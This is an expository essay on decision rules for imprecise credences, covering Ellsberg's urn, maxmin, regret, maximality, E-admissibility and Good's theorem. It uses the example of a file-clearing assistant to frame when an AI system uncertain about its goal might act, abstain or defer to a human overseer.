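# Decision rules for imprecise credences, and whether AI agents should defer when unsure of their goals

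## Imprecise credences and uncertainty about a goal

An agent has imprecise credences when its evidence supports a set of probability distributions without singling one out. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for about a century over whether a rational agent can have imprecise credences, and how it should choose if it does. These questions also arise for artificial intelligence, because an AI system's instructions often leave open what its users want, and the evidence about their wishes may be too limited to support exact probabilities. Such a system can carry out its plan, do nothing, or propose the plan to a human and wait for an answer.

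### Credence, expected utility and the single prior

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability: 0 stands for certainty that the proposition is false and 1 for certainty that it is true. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. Together they yield the expected utility of an option *f* under a probability distribution *p*:

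E_p(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *f*(*s*)

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, and *f*(*s*) is the option's utility in state *s*. If the credence in rain is 0.4, a bet that gains 10 if it rains and loses 5 otherwise has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.

A precise Bayesian starts with exactly one such distribution, its prior. When it learns a proposition E, it changes its credence in each proposition X to the conditional probability *p*(X and E) / *p*(E). It then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

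The best-known argument for a single prior rests on Leonard Savage's 1954 proof that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under one probability distribution and one utility function. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) takes this result as the starting point for its criticism. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two options have the same outcome in some state, what that outcome is makes no difference to the choice between them.

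### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that no single prior can explain. His most famous case is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the subject doesn't know. Someone draws one ball at random, and the subject chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

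| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Suppose someone with these preferences has precise credences *r*, *b* and *y* in red, black and yellow, and let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0. Preferring I to II requires *r* > *b*, while preferring IV to III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, and any other utility function that ranks $100 above $0 gives the same two inequalities. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, since the second pair of bets differs from the first only in what both bets pay on yellow.

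Ellsberg collected his answers informally, by asking people about hypothetical bets. He was struck that some of them, including Savage, kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms. Many experimental subjects have since chosen the same way, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than its fame suggests. The same entry reports a deflationary explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet probably has some advantage, and people may carry that suspicion over to the urn. If so, a precise Bayesian who suspects a rigged urn could make the usual choices. These results therefore show that the pattern is orderly and that people will defend it, but they don't settle whether people ought to choose that way.

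A fixation on the worst prize cannot explain the pattern, because all four bets have the same worst prize and the same best prize. The bets differ in how much the subject knows about the chance of winning. Ellsberg called this feature of a person's information "ambiguity", and it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict.

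### Sets of priors

The subject at the urn knows that the probability of red is 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 is divided between black and yellow. Ellsberg described this information by the collection of all distributions that fit it, which are those with *r* = 1/3, *b* anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and *y* = 2/3 − *b*. Such a collection is called a set of priors, or credal set.

Each option has an expected utility under each prior in the set. Its lower expectation is the smallest of these values and its upper expectation is the largest. If utility equals dollars, the expectation of bet II under each prior is 100 × *b*. Since *b* runs from 0 to 2/3, the lower expectation is $0 and the upper expectation is about $66.67. Bet I has an expectation of $33.33 under every prior, so its lower and upper expectations are the same. For bet III they are $33.33 and $100, and for bet IV both are $66.67.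 An agent that ranks bets by their lower expectations, as maxmin expected utility prescribes, will make both of the usual choices, preferring bet I to bet II ($33.33 against $0) and bet IV to bet III ($66.67 against $33.33).

Recording only an interval for each colour would lose information. Black and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, but their probabilities add up to 2/3 under every prior in the set, so bet IV has an exact value. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The agent is more confident of red than of black only if every member is.

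An agent with a set of priors can decline both sides of a bet. Suppose bet II costs $30. Buying it has an expectation between −$30 and $36.67, and selling it at that price has an expectation between −$36.67 and $30. Both lower expectations are negative, so an agent that requires a non-negative lower expectation will neither buy nor sell. A precise Bayesian cannot decline both sides under the same test, because if buying has expectation *e*, selling has −*e*, and at least one of these is non-negative.

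Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended indeterminate probabilities from the 1970s on, held that the set contains the probability functions that are permissible for assessing expected utility, and that the agent may know exactly which ones they are. The set is easy to misread as describing an agent that has one true prior and is unsure what it is, a reading Levi rejected. The difference matters for explaining the subject's choices at the urn. If one hidden prior governed those choices, they would maximise expected utility under that prior, which the two inequalities above rule out.

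### The argument over imprecision

Most defenders of imprecise credences argue from evidence rather than from the urn. Carr (2019) gathers their main statements in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* in order to oppose them. One is from Levi, who held in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) that even people with all the mental powers Bayesians attribute to them often ought not to have precise probability judgements or precise utility functions. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the field its name, held that when there is little evidence about a proposition, beliefs about it should be indeterminate to reflect that lack.

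James Joyce's 2010 version uses a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. The agent has no idea which bias its coin has. A precise Bayesian might spread its credence evenly over all the biases. It then regards every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally likely, so it gives fewer than 17 heads a probability of 17/101. This exceeds the 1/6 probability that a fair die lands on one by 1/606, so the agent must think it a mistake to bet $100 on the die landing on one when it could bet the money on fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about such a coin to be entitled to that opinion.

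A related complaint is that a single number cannot show how much evidence it is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes three tennis matches that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined. In the first, the observer knows that the players are equally good. In the second, the observer has never heard of either player. In the third, one player is far better, but the observer does not know which. A credence of 0.5 that the first server wins seems natural in all three cases, though the observer's knowledge is quite different in each.

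Precise Bayesians answer the tennis example by saying that the amount of evidence appears in how far a credence would move if more came in. Under the even spread over biases, a single head raises the credence in heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.667. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, one more head raises it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. The prior's conditional probabilities therefore reflect the difference between ignorance and knowledge. But this answer doesn't explain the preference for betting on the well-tested coin. The credence in heads is 0.5 for both coins today, so an agent that maximises expected utility will be indifferent between the two bets.

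Carr gives another argument against imprecise credences, using an example from Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*. A stranger pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No precise credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems right. But the evidence does not favor an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over one that ends at 0.80001 either, so using an interval only moves the arbitrariness from the number to the endpoints. The natural repair is to replace the sharp endpoints with weights, so that some probabilities in the set count for more than others. Carr argues that these weights are ordinary precise credences about which credences the evidence supports. The agent can therefore use them to average the probabilities in the set and maximise expected utility as before.

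Carr grants that a defender of sets could still resist her argument by insisting that the weights stand for some other state of mind, or by accepting vague endpoints. On the most conservative version of her proposal, which she mentions but does not insist on, an agent betting on a proposition should act on its credence in that proposition, regardless of any doubts about whether that credence is the rational one. With a set of priors, by contrast, those doubts can change what the agent does.

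### Risk, imprecision and incomplete preferences

The urn example involves uncertainty about facts. Uncertainty about a goal is different, and the literature describes several conditions that are easy to confuse with it. An everyday example can help distinguish them, in which a small firm tells a software assistant to clear the old files off a shared drive.

The assistant faces *risk* when it does not know what will happen but does know the probabilities. If good records show that 2% of drives of this model fail within a year, the assistant knows the probability that this one will fail, just as it would know the probability of drawing red from Ellsberg's urn.

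The assistant faces *imprecision about the world* when it cannot settle on a probability for a matter of fact. For example, a colleague might need one of the old folders next month. The assistant has no record of how often this happens, and any probability from 5% to 50% fits what it knows. The subject who bets on black faces the same kind of imprecision.

*Imprecision about the utility function* can remain after all such facts are known. The assistant may know exactly which files will vanish and who will open them, but not whether the firm would consider the loss of its old drafts a gain or a harm. Bradley and Drechsler say an agent faces "ethical uncertainty" when it cannot assign precise utilities to consequences, and they treat the severity of uncertainty as a separate dimension. The uncertainty is mild if the agent can assign a definite probability to each candidate utility function,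 and severe if its information allows only a partial judgement. A set of priors is a suitable way to represent severe uncertainty.

Finally, the owner of the firm may have *incomplete preferences*. She knows everything relevant and still does not rank a tidy drive against a complete archive. If she were indifferent, adding a small bonus to the tidy drive, such as an extra gigabyte of free space, would make her prefer it. With incomplete preferences, she may remain undecided even with the bonus.

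Economists' models show how closely these gaps in preference can resemble uncertainty. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) represents an incomplete ranking by a set of utility functions, where one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set ranks it at least as high. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes an agent that is indecisive in its beliefs, with many priors and one utility function, from an agent that is indecisive in its tastes, with one prior and many utility functions. Either agent may fail to rank the same two options. The source of the gap matters a good deal for an assistant, because asking its owner can help if she has a definite wish that the assistant doesn't know, but she may have no answer to give if her own preferences are incomplete.

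The assistant can apply the same mathematics to a goal as to an urn by treating "the firm wants these files gone" as another claim about the world that may be true or false, and assigning it probabilities. Bradley and Drechsler allow conversions of this sort but argue that the resulting uncertainty is more severe than the original. That seems right for the shared drive. Records of drive failures are plentiful, while the assistant may have only one sentence from which to work out what the firm means by "old".

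### Acting, abstaining and deferring

The *intended goal* of an AI system is what its designers or users want it to pursue. A system is uncertain about its goal when it treats the intended goal as not fully known and its evidence, such as instructions, past corrections or training data, is consistent with more than one candidate. Developers often train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour and is used in place of the intended goal in training or planning. A reward model is a guess about what people want, and several can fit the same data but score a new case differently.

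Suppose the assistant has narrowed its task down to two candidates. If the firm wants the old files gone, deleting them is worth 10. If the firm wants them moved to an archive, deleting them is worth −40. Leaving the drive alone is worth 0 either way. The assistant's priors put the probability that the firm wants the files gone anywhere between 0.6 and 0.95. The expected utility of deleting therefore ranges from 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10 (the lower expectation) to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 (the upper expectation). Deleting is better than leaving the drive alone under every prior that puts the probability above 0.8, and worse under every prior that puts it below. A precise Bayesian with a credence of 0.85 would face no such conflict, because deleting would have an expected utility of 2.5.

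The assistant has three options. It can *act* by carrying out the plan and deleting the files, *abstain* by doing nothing, or *defer* by proposing the plan to an *overseer*, who can approve or reject it. An overseer is a human or group of humans entitled to approve, correct or stop the system.

Abstaining from action is different from suspending judgement. An assistant with no settled view of the firm's wishes still makes a choice when it leaves the drive alone, and if the drive fills up over the weekend, nobody can save their work on Monday. The example set the value of doing nothing at 0 for convenience, but in other cases doing nothing may be the worst option. Deferring takes up the overseer's time and delays the work, and it helps only to the extent that the overseer can tell a good plan from a bad one. Researchers have studied a simple version of the choice of whether to defer as the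 off-switch game, in which a robot may let a human decide whether to switch it off.

Even a Bayesian with a single prior and a credence of 0.85 has something to gain from asking an overseer who knows what the firm wants. The question is whether expectations ranging from −10 to 7.5 give the assistant a reason to defer that a single expectation of 2.5 would not.

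## Rules for choosing with a set of priors

When an agent has a set of priors, each option has a range of expected utilities, and these ranges often overlap. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have proposed rules for choosing between them. Some rules reduce each range to one number. Others compare the options prior by prior and eliminate those that fail the comparison, which may leave several options.

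### Six acts and one coin

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules on a small example. The agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability *h* between 0.28 and 0.70, and it must choose one of six acts. Each act's expected utility is linear in *h*, so its minimum and maximum are at the ends of the range. The last column of the table shows the most an act can fall short of the best act under the same prior. Act 2 is best at *h* = 0.28, with an expected utility of 2.88, and act 1 is best at *h* = 0.70, with 2.80.

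| Act | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4*h* | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4*h* | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + *h* | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5*h* | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4*h* − 0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

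A precise Bayesian would choose act 2 if its credence in heads were below 0.4, act 3 if it were between 0.4 and 2/3, and act 1 if it were higher. The best act therefore depends on which prior in the set is used.

*Maxmin expected utility* gives each act *f* the value

min over *p* in *C* of E_p(*f*)

where *C* is the set of priors, and picks the act with the highest value. Here that is act 5, at 2.35. Troffaes likens the rule to playing a game against nature, where nature picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent. If the set contains every possible distribution, the rule simply compares the acts' worst outcomes.

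With more than two states, finding the minimum takes a little more work. *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) gives an example with three states, numbered 1 to 3. An expert judges that the expected state number is at most 2 and that state 3 has probability at most 0.3. The distributions that satisfy both judgements form a polygon with four corners. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum always lies at a corner. An act with utilities 6, 3 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3 has expected utilities of 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.3 at the corners, so its lower expectation is 3.

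The *Hurwicz rule*, which economists also call alpha-maxmin, takes the upper expectation into account as well. It gives each act the value

*a* × (lower expectation) + (1 − *a*) × (upper expectation)

where *a* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the agent's caution. Setting *a* = 1 gives maxmin. On the coin, the rule picks act 2 if *a* is below 1/7, act 3 if it is between 1/7 and 5/6, and act 5 above that. Utkin and Augustin point out that Ellsberg himself suggested a compromise of this kind, which later readers often overlook.

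*Minimax regret* looks at shortfalls. An act's value is

max over *p* in *C* of [ (highest expected utility of any act under *p*) − E_p(*f*) ]

and the rule picks the act for which this is smallest. Act 5 wins again, with 0.53 against 0.60 for act 3. But this result depends on which other acts are available. Without act 2, the best the agent could do at *h* = 0.28 would be 2.35, so act 3 would never fall short by more than 0.10, while act 5 could still fall short by 0.45. Taking away an act that the agent was not going to choose would switch its choice from act 5 to act 3. Maxmin cannot behave this way, since an act's lower expectation doesn't depend on the alternatives.

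*Maximality* permits an act *f* unless some single alternative *g* has E_p(*g*) > E_p(*f*) for every *p* in *C*. It rules out acts 4 and 6, because under every prior in the set act 5 beats act 4, and act 1 beats act 6 by 0.3 − 0.4*h*. Acts 1 and 6 have to be compared prior by prior because their ranges of expected value overlap almost completely. The other four acts remain permissible.

*E-admissibility* permits *f* only if, under at least one *p* in *C*, no alternative has a higher expected utility than *f*. That leaves acts 1, 2 and 3. Act 5 is excluded because act 2 has a higher expected utility whenever *h* is below 0.4125 and act 3 does whenever *h* is above 0.35, and together these cover every value of *h*.

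Every E-admissible act is maximal, and so is every act that maxmin picks. Maximality and E-admissibility can differ only when there are at least three options.

### The theorem behind maxmin

The main formal support for maxmin comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), a working paper later published in a journal in 1989. They asked what preferences an agent must have if it chooses by lower expectation.

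In their framework, an act assigns to each state a lottery with known probabilities, so acts can be mixed. In each state, a half-and-half mixture of *f* and *g* gives an even chance of *f*'s lottery or *g*'s lottery. Expected utility theory for such acts relies on the independence axiom, under which the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when it prefers a mixture of *f* with any third act *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*.

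Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, gives a reason to doubt independence. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 on black and one that pays $100 on yellow. If a fair coin decides which bet it holds, its chance of winning is exactly one third, whatever the urn contains. Independence requires the agent to find this arrangement no better than the bet on yellow alone. But an agent that dislikes unknown chances has a reason to prefer the mixture, which is a hedge because each bet pays where the other does not.

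Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker axioms. *Certainty-independence* requires independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state and so cannot serve as a hedge. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Full independence implies both axioms, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser also satisfies them. The remaining, standard axioms require that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and that the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

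The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a closed, convex set *C* of probability distributions such that the agent weakly prefers *f* to *g* exactly when

min over *p* in *C* of E_p(*u*(*f*)) ≥ min over *p* in *C* of E_p(*u*(*g*))

A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. The preferences determine *C* uniquely and *u* up to the choice of zero and unit.

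The proof shows where the minimum comes from. Constant acts satisfy full independence among themselves, so the standard theory supplies a utility function for them. Every other act is as good as some constant act, whose utility becomes the act's value. Certainty-independence ensures that doubling an act's utilities doubles its value, and that adding 5 to its utility in every state adds 5 to its value. Uncertainty aversion ensures that when two acts' utilities are added state by state, the value of the sum is at least the sum of the two values. Gilboa and Schmeidler then prove that any valuation with these properties is the minimum of a family of ordinary expectations. The probabilities used in those expectations make up *C*.

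Anyone who rejects maxmin must reject at least one of the theorem's axioms. But the theorem does not show that an agent whose evidence supports a set of priors ought to evaluate acts by their lowest expected utility across that set. The *C* in the theorem comes from the agent's preferences, and Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, explain that it combines what the agent knows with its attitude toward not knowing. Someone who bets on a coin as if heads had a probability of exactly 0.5 may have tested the coin, or may know nothing about it and not mind. Likewise, an agent told only that a probability lies in some large set may behave as if it took the minimum expected utility over a smaller set.

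The axioms also include completeness, which many defenders of imprecise credences reject. Gilboa and Marinacci describe an alternative by Truman Bewley that keeps full independence but requires completeness only among constant acts. The agent again has a set of priors, but now prefers one act to another only when every prior in the set agrees, which is essentially the comparison that maximality uses. The maxmin theory handles Ellsberg's choices by weakening independence so that the agent can rank every pair of acts, whereas Bewley's theory lets the agent leave some pairs unranked. Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler later combined the two theories, using the same set of priors for both. In their account, unanimity represents the preferences the agent is sure of, and maxmin represents the choices it makes when it has to choose.

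### Giving priors different weights

If *C* contains the probabilities that fit the evidence, judging an act by the worst of them can seem, in Gilboa and Marinacci's words, "almost paranoid". The Hurwicz rule is the simplest remedy, but it has proved hard to support with a theorem like the one for maxmin. Under maxmin, an agent's choices determine its set of priors, but under the Hurwicz rule they don't when *a* lies strictly between 0 and 1. Two later models let every prior in the set count to some degree.

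Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give the agent a second-order probability μ over the priors themselves. Its value for an act is

the average, weighted by μ, of φ(E_p(*u*(*f*)))

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the weights merge the priors into one and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian, which is where Carr's argument about weighted sets leads. If φ bends downward, low expectations count for more than high ones. In this way the model separates what the agent believes, which μ describes, from its attitude to ambiguity, which φ describes.

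Suppose the agent gives *h* = 0.28 and *h* = 0.70 equal weight in Troffaes's coin example. If φ is linear, the agent prefers act 3, which averages 2.49, to act 5. If instead φ(*x*) = −e^(−*kx*), where a larger *k* means stronger aversion to ambiguity, the agent prefers act 3 until *k* reaches about 9.7 and act 5 after that. Klibanoff and colleagues note that maxmin is the limiting case of infinite aversion.

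This flexibility requires the agent to have a probability μ over probabilities, and limited evidence may not support that any better than it supports a single prior. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the model a new axiomatic foundation for a case where the agent believes that data could eventually reveal the true distribution, which makes μ easier to interpret.

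The variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, keep the minimum but attach a penalty *c*(*p*) to each distribution:

min over *p* of [ E_p(*u*(*f*)) + *c*(*p*) ]

The higher the penalty on a distribution, the less that distribution can lower an act's value. If *c* is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the formula becomes maxmin. A different *c*, which grows as *p* departs from a reference model, yields the preferences that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use in macroeconomics for agents who suspect that their model is only approximately right. In the coin example, let the penalty be half the distance between *h* and 0.5. Act 3 then has a value of 2.28 + 0.11 = 2.39 and beats act 5, because the prior that gives act 3 its lowest expected value is also the one farthest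 from the reference.

### Options that no prior recommends

On Troffaes's coin, maxmin picks an act that is not best under any prior. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a simpler example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003). There are two states, and the first has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Option *f* yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, option *g* yields 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and option *h* yields 0.4 in both. The lower expectations are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4, so maxmin picks *h*. But under every prior, at least one state has a probability of 0.5 or more, so either *f* or *g* has an expectation of at least 0.5. Option *h* is therefore not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because neither *f* nor *g* beats it under every prior.

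Isaac Levi thought this counts decisively against maxmin. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi, 1999), he considers a choice between two gambles and a safe option R for an agent who regards every probability from 0 to 1 as permissible.

| Option | First version: state 1 | First version: state 2 | Second version: state 1 | Second version: state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 55 | −45 | 45 | −55 |
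| G2 | −45 | 55 | −55 | 45 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, the better of the two gambles is worth at least 5 under any prior, so R is never best. In the second version, R is best whenever the probability of state 1 is between 0.45 and 0.55. Levi holds that this difference matters, and E-admissibility accordingly excludes R only in the first version. Maxmin requires R in both versions. Maximality permits all three options in both, because it compares options only in pairs, and in no pair is one option better under every prior.

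Levi argues that an agent should not judge an option acceptable when no probability it regards as permissible makes that option best, just as a person should not judge a proposition true after ruling it out. Even an agent that doubts which distribution to use knows that R is a mistake under each of them.

A defender of maxmin can reply that an agent with no idea which gamble is better may reasonably choose R to limit its error. In the first version, R is never best, but it falls short of the best option by at most 55, while either gamble can fall short by 100. Minimax regret therefore picks R too. Levi's analogy with belief leaves this out, because a belief is either true or false, whereas an option can be nearly as good as the best.

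The choice between these rules matters less if the agent can choose at random between options. In the first version, an even chance of G1 or G2 has an expected utility of 5 in both states, so maxmin prefers it to R. In Troffaes's coin example, taking act 2 with probability 0.2 and act 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which beats act 5. Peter Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility allow the same options when all such mixtures are available and the set of priors is convex and includes its boundary. Under those conditions, any option that maxmin picks is also best under at least one prior.

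Levi was unimpressed by this answer. He thought that situations in which every mixture is available are the exception, and that if they were the rule, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. He seems right that some decisions don't allow mixing. For example, a patient may be unable to commit to letting a random draw decide whether to have an operation. But Levi's example is much less convincing when drawing lots is easy and the agent will abide by the result.

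### Where the edge of the set lies

Maxmin's choice can depend on a boundary that the evidence does not fix. On the coin, act 3 has a lower expectation of 2 plus the lowest *h* in the set, so it beats act 5 if the lowest *h* is above 0.35 and loses if it is below. Moving the lowest *h* from 0.34 to 0.36 therefore changes the decision, and few bodies of evidence could settle which of these values is correct. Elga makes the same point about the bag of toothpaste and jellyfish, but here it affects which act is chosen.

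Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of John, who is 70, smokes and has high cholesterol. Five online calculators put his ten-year risk of heart disease at 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. Suppose that the disease would reduce his utility by 100 units and that full insurance would reduce it by 40. If his set of priors runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, going uninsured has a lower expectation of −53, so under maxmin he insures. If he had found only the first three calculators, the lower expectation would have been −27 and he would not insure. A single estimate above 40% is enough to make him insure, however many lower estimates there are. If he instead used the simple average of the five, 36%, he would not insure.

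One reply, based on Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, is that the set is whatever the agent's preferences reveal, so the agent can't draw it wrongly. This protects the agent from criticism but doesn't help John, who wants to know what to prefer. Another reply is that a precise Bayesian also has thresholds. Its choice about the coin changes at 0.4 and at 2/3, and its prior may be just as arbitrary as the edge of a set. That is fair, but when a precise Bayesian weighs John's five estimates, each has some influence, while maxmin gives all the influence to the most extreme one, which is often the least trustworthy.

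The smooth and variational models reduce this dependence, since a prior at the edge can enter with a small weight or a large penalty. But somebody then has to choose the weights or penalties instead of the edge. How serious the problem is depends on where the set came from. In Ellsberg's urn, the number of balls fixes the set, so *b* indisputably stops at 2/3, but in the calculator case somebody has to decide which calculators to include.

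Troffaes observes that narrowing the set of priors can only remove options from those that maximality and E-admissibility permit. Under maxmin, new evidence that narrows the set may instead replace the single chosen option with a different one.

### When a rule permits too much

The opposite complaint about the permissive rules is that they may rule out too few acts to help an agent decide. In Troffaes's coin example, maximality permits four of the six acts and E-admissibility permits three. If the agent knew nothing about the coin, maximality would permit all six.

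Levi responds by adding a second step, in which the agent may choose among the E-admissible options by some further consideration, such as the highest lower expectation, which he calls security. In the coin example this selects act 3, whose lower expectation is 2.28, against 1.12 for act 1 and 1.20 for act 2. The two-step procedure is therefore as decisive as maxmin here, and it never recommends an option that is suboptimal under every prior. Walley would allow the same second step after maximality, where it selects act 5, as maxmin does, because the maxmin choice always survives the first step. Neither Levi nor Walley requires the agent to use security. For Levi, using it expresses a further value the agent holds, not a belief that the worst prior is likely.

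Under the two-step procedure, adding an option can make a previously rejected one acceptable. If the agent is offered only G1 and R in the first version of Levi's problem, it finds both E-admissible and chooses R for its security. Adding G2 makes R no longer E-admissible, and G1 becomes acceptable. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who proposed a maxmin rule in 1982, saw it as an advantage of their rule that lower expectations rank all options in one stable order. Levi accepts the instability because he thinks the agent has no overall ranking of these options for its choices to reveal.

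Bewley proposed that the agent keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior. Gilboa and Marinacci think this plausibly describes how organisations behave, but they note that many regard it as less than rational. The rule also makes the choice depend on where the agent starts, since an agent already holding either act 1 or act 2 would keep it.

A defender of the permissive rules can also accept the complaint. If the evidence does not favour one act over another, a rule that picks one anyway relies on something other than the evidence, such as the agent's caution. The indecision also goes away as evidence comes in. If the agent learned that *h* lies between 0.45 and 0.60, Act 3 would be best under every prior, and all five rules would choose it.

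### The complete-class argument for a single prior

The complete class argument for precise Bayesianism does not depend on the dispute over evidence. It goes back to Abraham Wald's statistical work of the 1940s, and it concludes that an agent who does not choose as if it had a single prior is passing up something better. Wald called a class of decision rules complete if no rule outside it is worth considering.

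The argument requires that there are finitely many states and options, that utilities are precise, that the agent's choice does not influence which state obtains, and that the agent may draw lots among its options. Under these conditions, if an option does not maximise expected utility under any probability distribution, some mixture of the other options gives a higher utility in every state. Schervish and colleagues prove a more general theorem about sets of priors, and this result is the case where the set contains every distribution. That set includes the distributions that put all their probability on one state, so a mixture that is better under every distribution is also better in every state.

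Act 5, for example, pays 2.35 however the coin lands, while the mixture of acts 2 and 3 pays 2.4 either way. No attitude to uncertainty can justify taking 2.35 when 2.4 is available, so the agent should choose something that is best under some prior.

This conclusion means only that each choice would be justified by some prior. The prior may differ between choices, and it need not be the agent's credence. Levi likewise requires every acceptable option to be best under some permissible distribution, but lets the distribution vary from one choice to the next. E-admissibility fully satisfies the argument, and so does maxmin if the agent can choose by lot. If the agent can't, the argument does not apply, and no act on Troffaes's list does better than act 5 on both heads and tails.

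The precise Bayesian's argument for a single prior depends on considering several choices together. Suppose an agent that can draw lots faces both Troffaes's six acts and the first version of Levi's problem, with state 1 as heads and state 2 as tails on the same coin. If it applies maxmin to each problem separately, it picks the mixture worth 2.4 in the first and the even mixture of gambles worth 5 in the second, for a total worth 7.4 however the coin lands. The first choice is best only under a prior of 0.4 for heads, and the second only under a prior of 0.5. If the agent had instead taken act 3 in the first problem and, in the second, G1 with probability 0.495 and G2 otherwise, its total would have been worth 7.5 either way. By acting on two different priors, it gives up 0.1 however the coin lands.

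The agent has not lost money. Schervish and colleagues prove that maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility all avoid the cruder failure in which an agent strictly prefers each of a finite set of bets to not betting, but the bets together guarantee a loss. The agent has still done worse than it could have. Levi replies to a similar worry of Walley's that an agent that expects to face both problems should treat them as one. A maxmin agent that does so values the plan at 7.5 and chooses it. If the agent does not foresee the second problem, Levi sees nothing to regret in its first choice.

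So the argument applies to whole plans. If an agent can lay out all its future choices in advance and randomize among plans, it should adopt one that is best under some single prior. But an agent with a set of priors often won't want to carry out that plan once it has learned something new.

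## Learning and choosing in stages with a set of priors

A precise Bayesian never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. I. J. Good, a statistician, published the best-known proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), though Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had found versions of the result earlier. An agent with a set of priors has no such guarantee, and under some decision rules it will even pay to avoid the evidence. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the problem is the set of priors or how the agent chooses and plans ahead.

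### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose one of several options. It can choose now, or it can first learn which of the propositions E_1, E_2 and so on is true, where exactly one of them must be. Let V(*j*, *k*) be the expected utility of option *j* given E_k. If the agent chooses now, it picks the option with the highest average, which is worth

max over *j* of [ Σ *p*(E_k) × V(*j*, *k*) ]

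If it learns first, it can pick a different option for each proposition, so before learning it expects to get

Σ *p*(E_k) × [ max over *j* of V(*j*, *k*) ]

Let *a* be the option the agent would choose now. Whichever E_k it learns, *a* is still available, so the best option given E_k is at least as good as *a* given E_k. Weighting these inequalities by *p*(E_k) and summing them shows that learning first is worth at least as much as choosing now. Learning is strictly better if some E_k with positive probability would make another option better than *a*.

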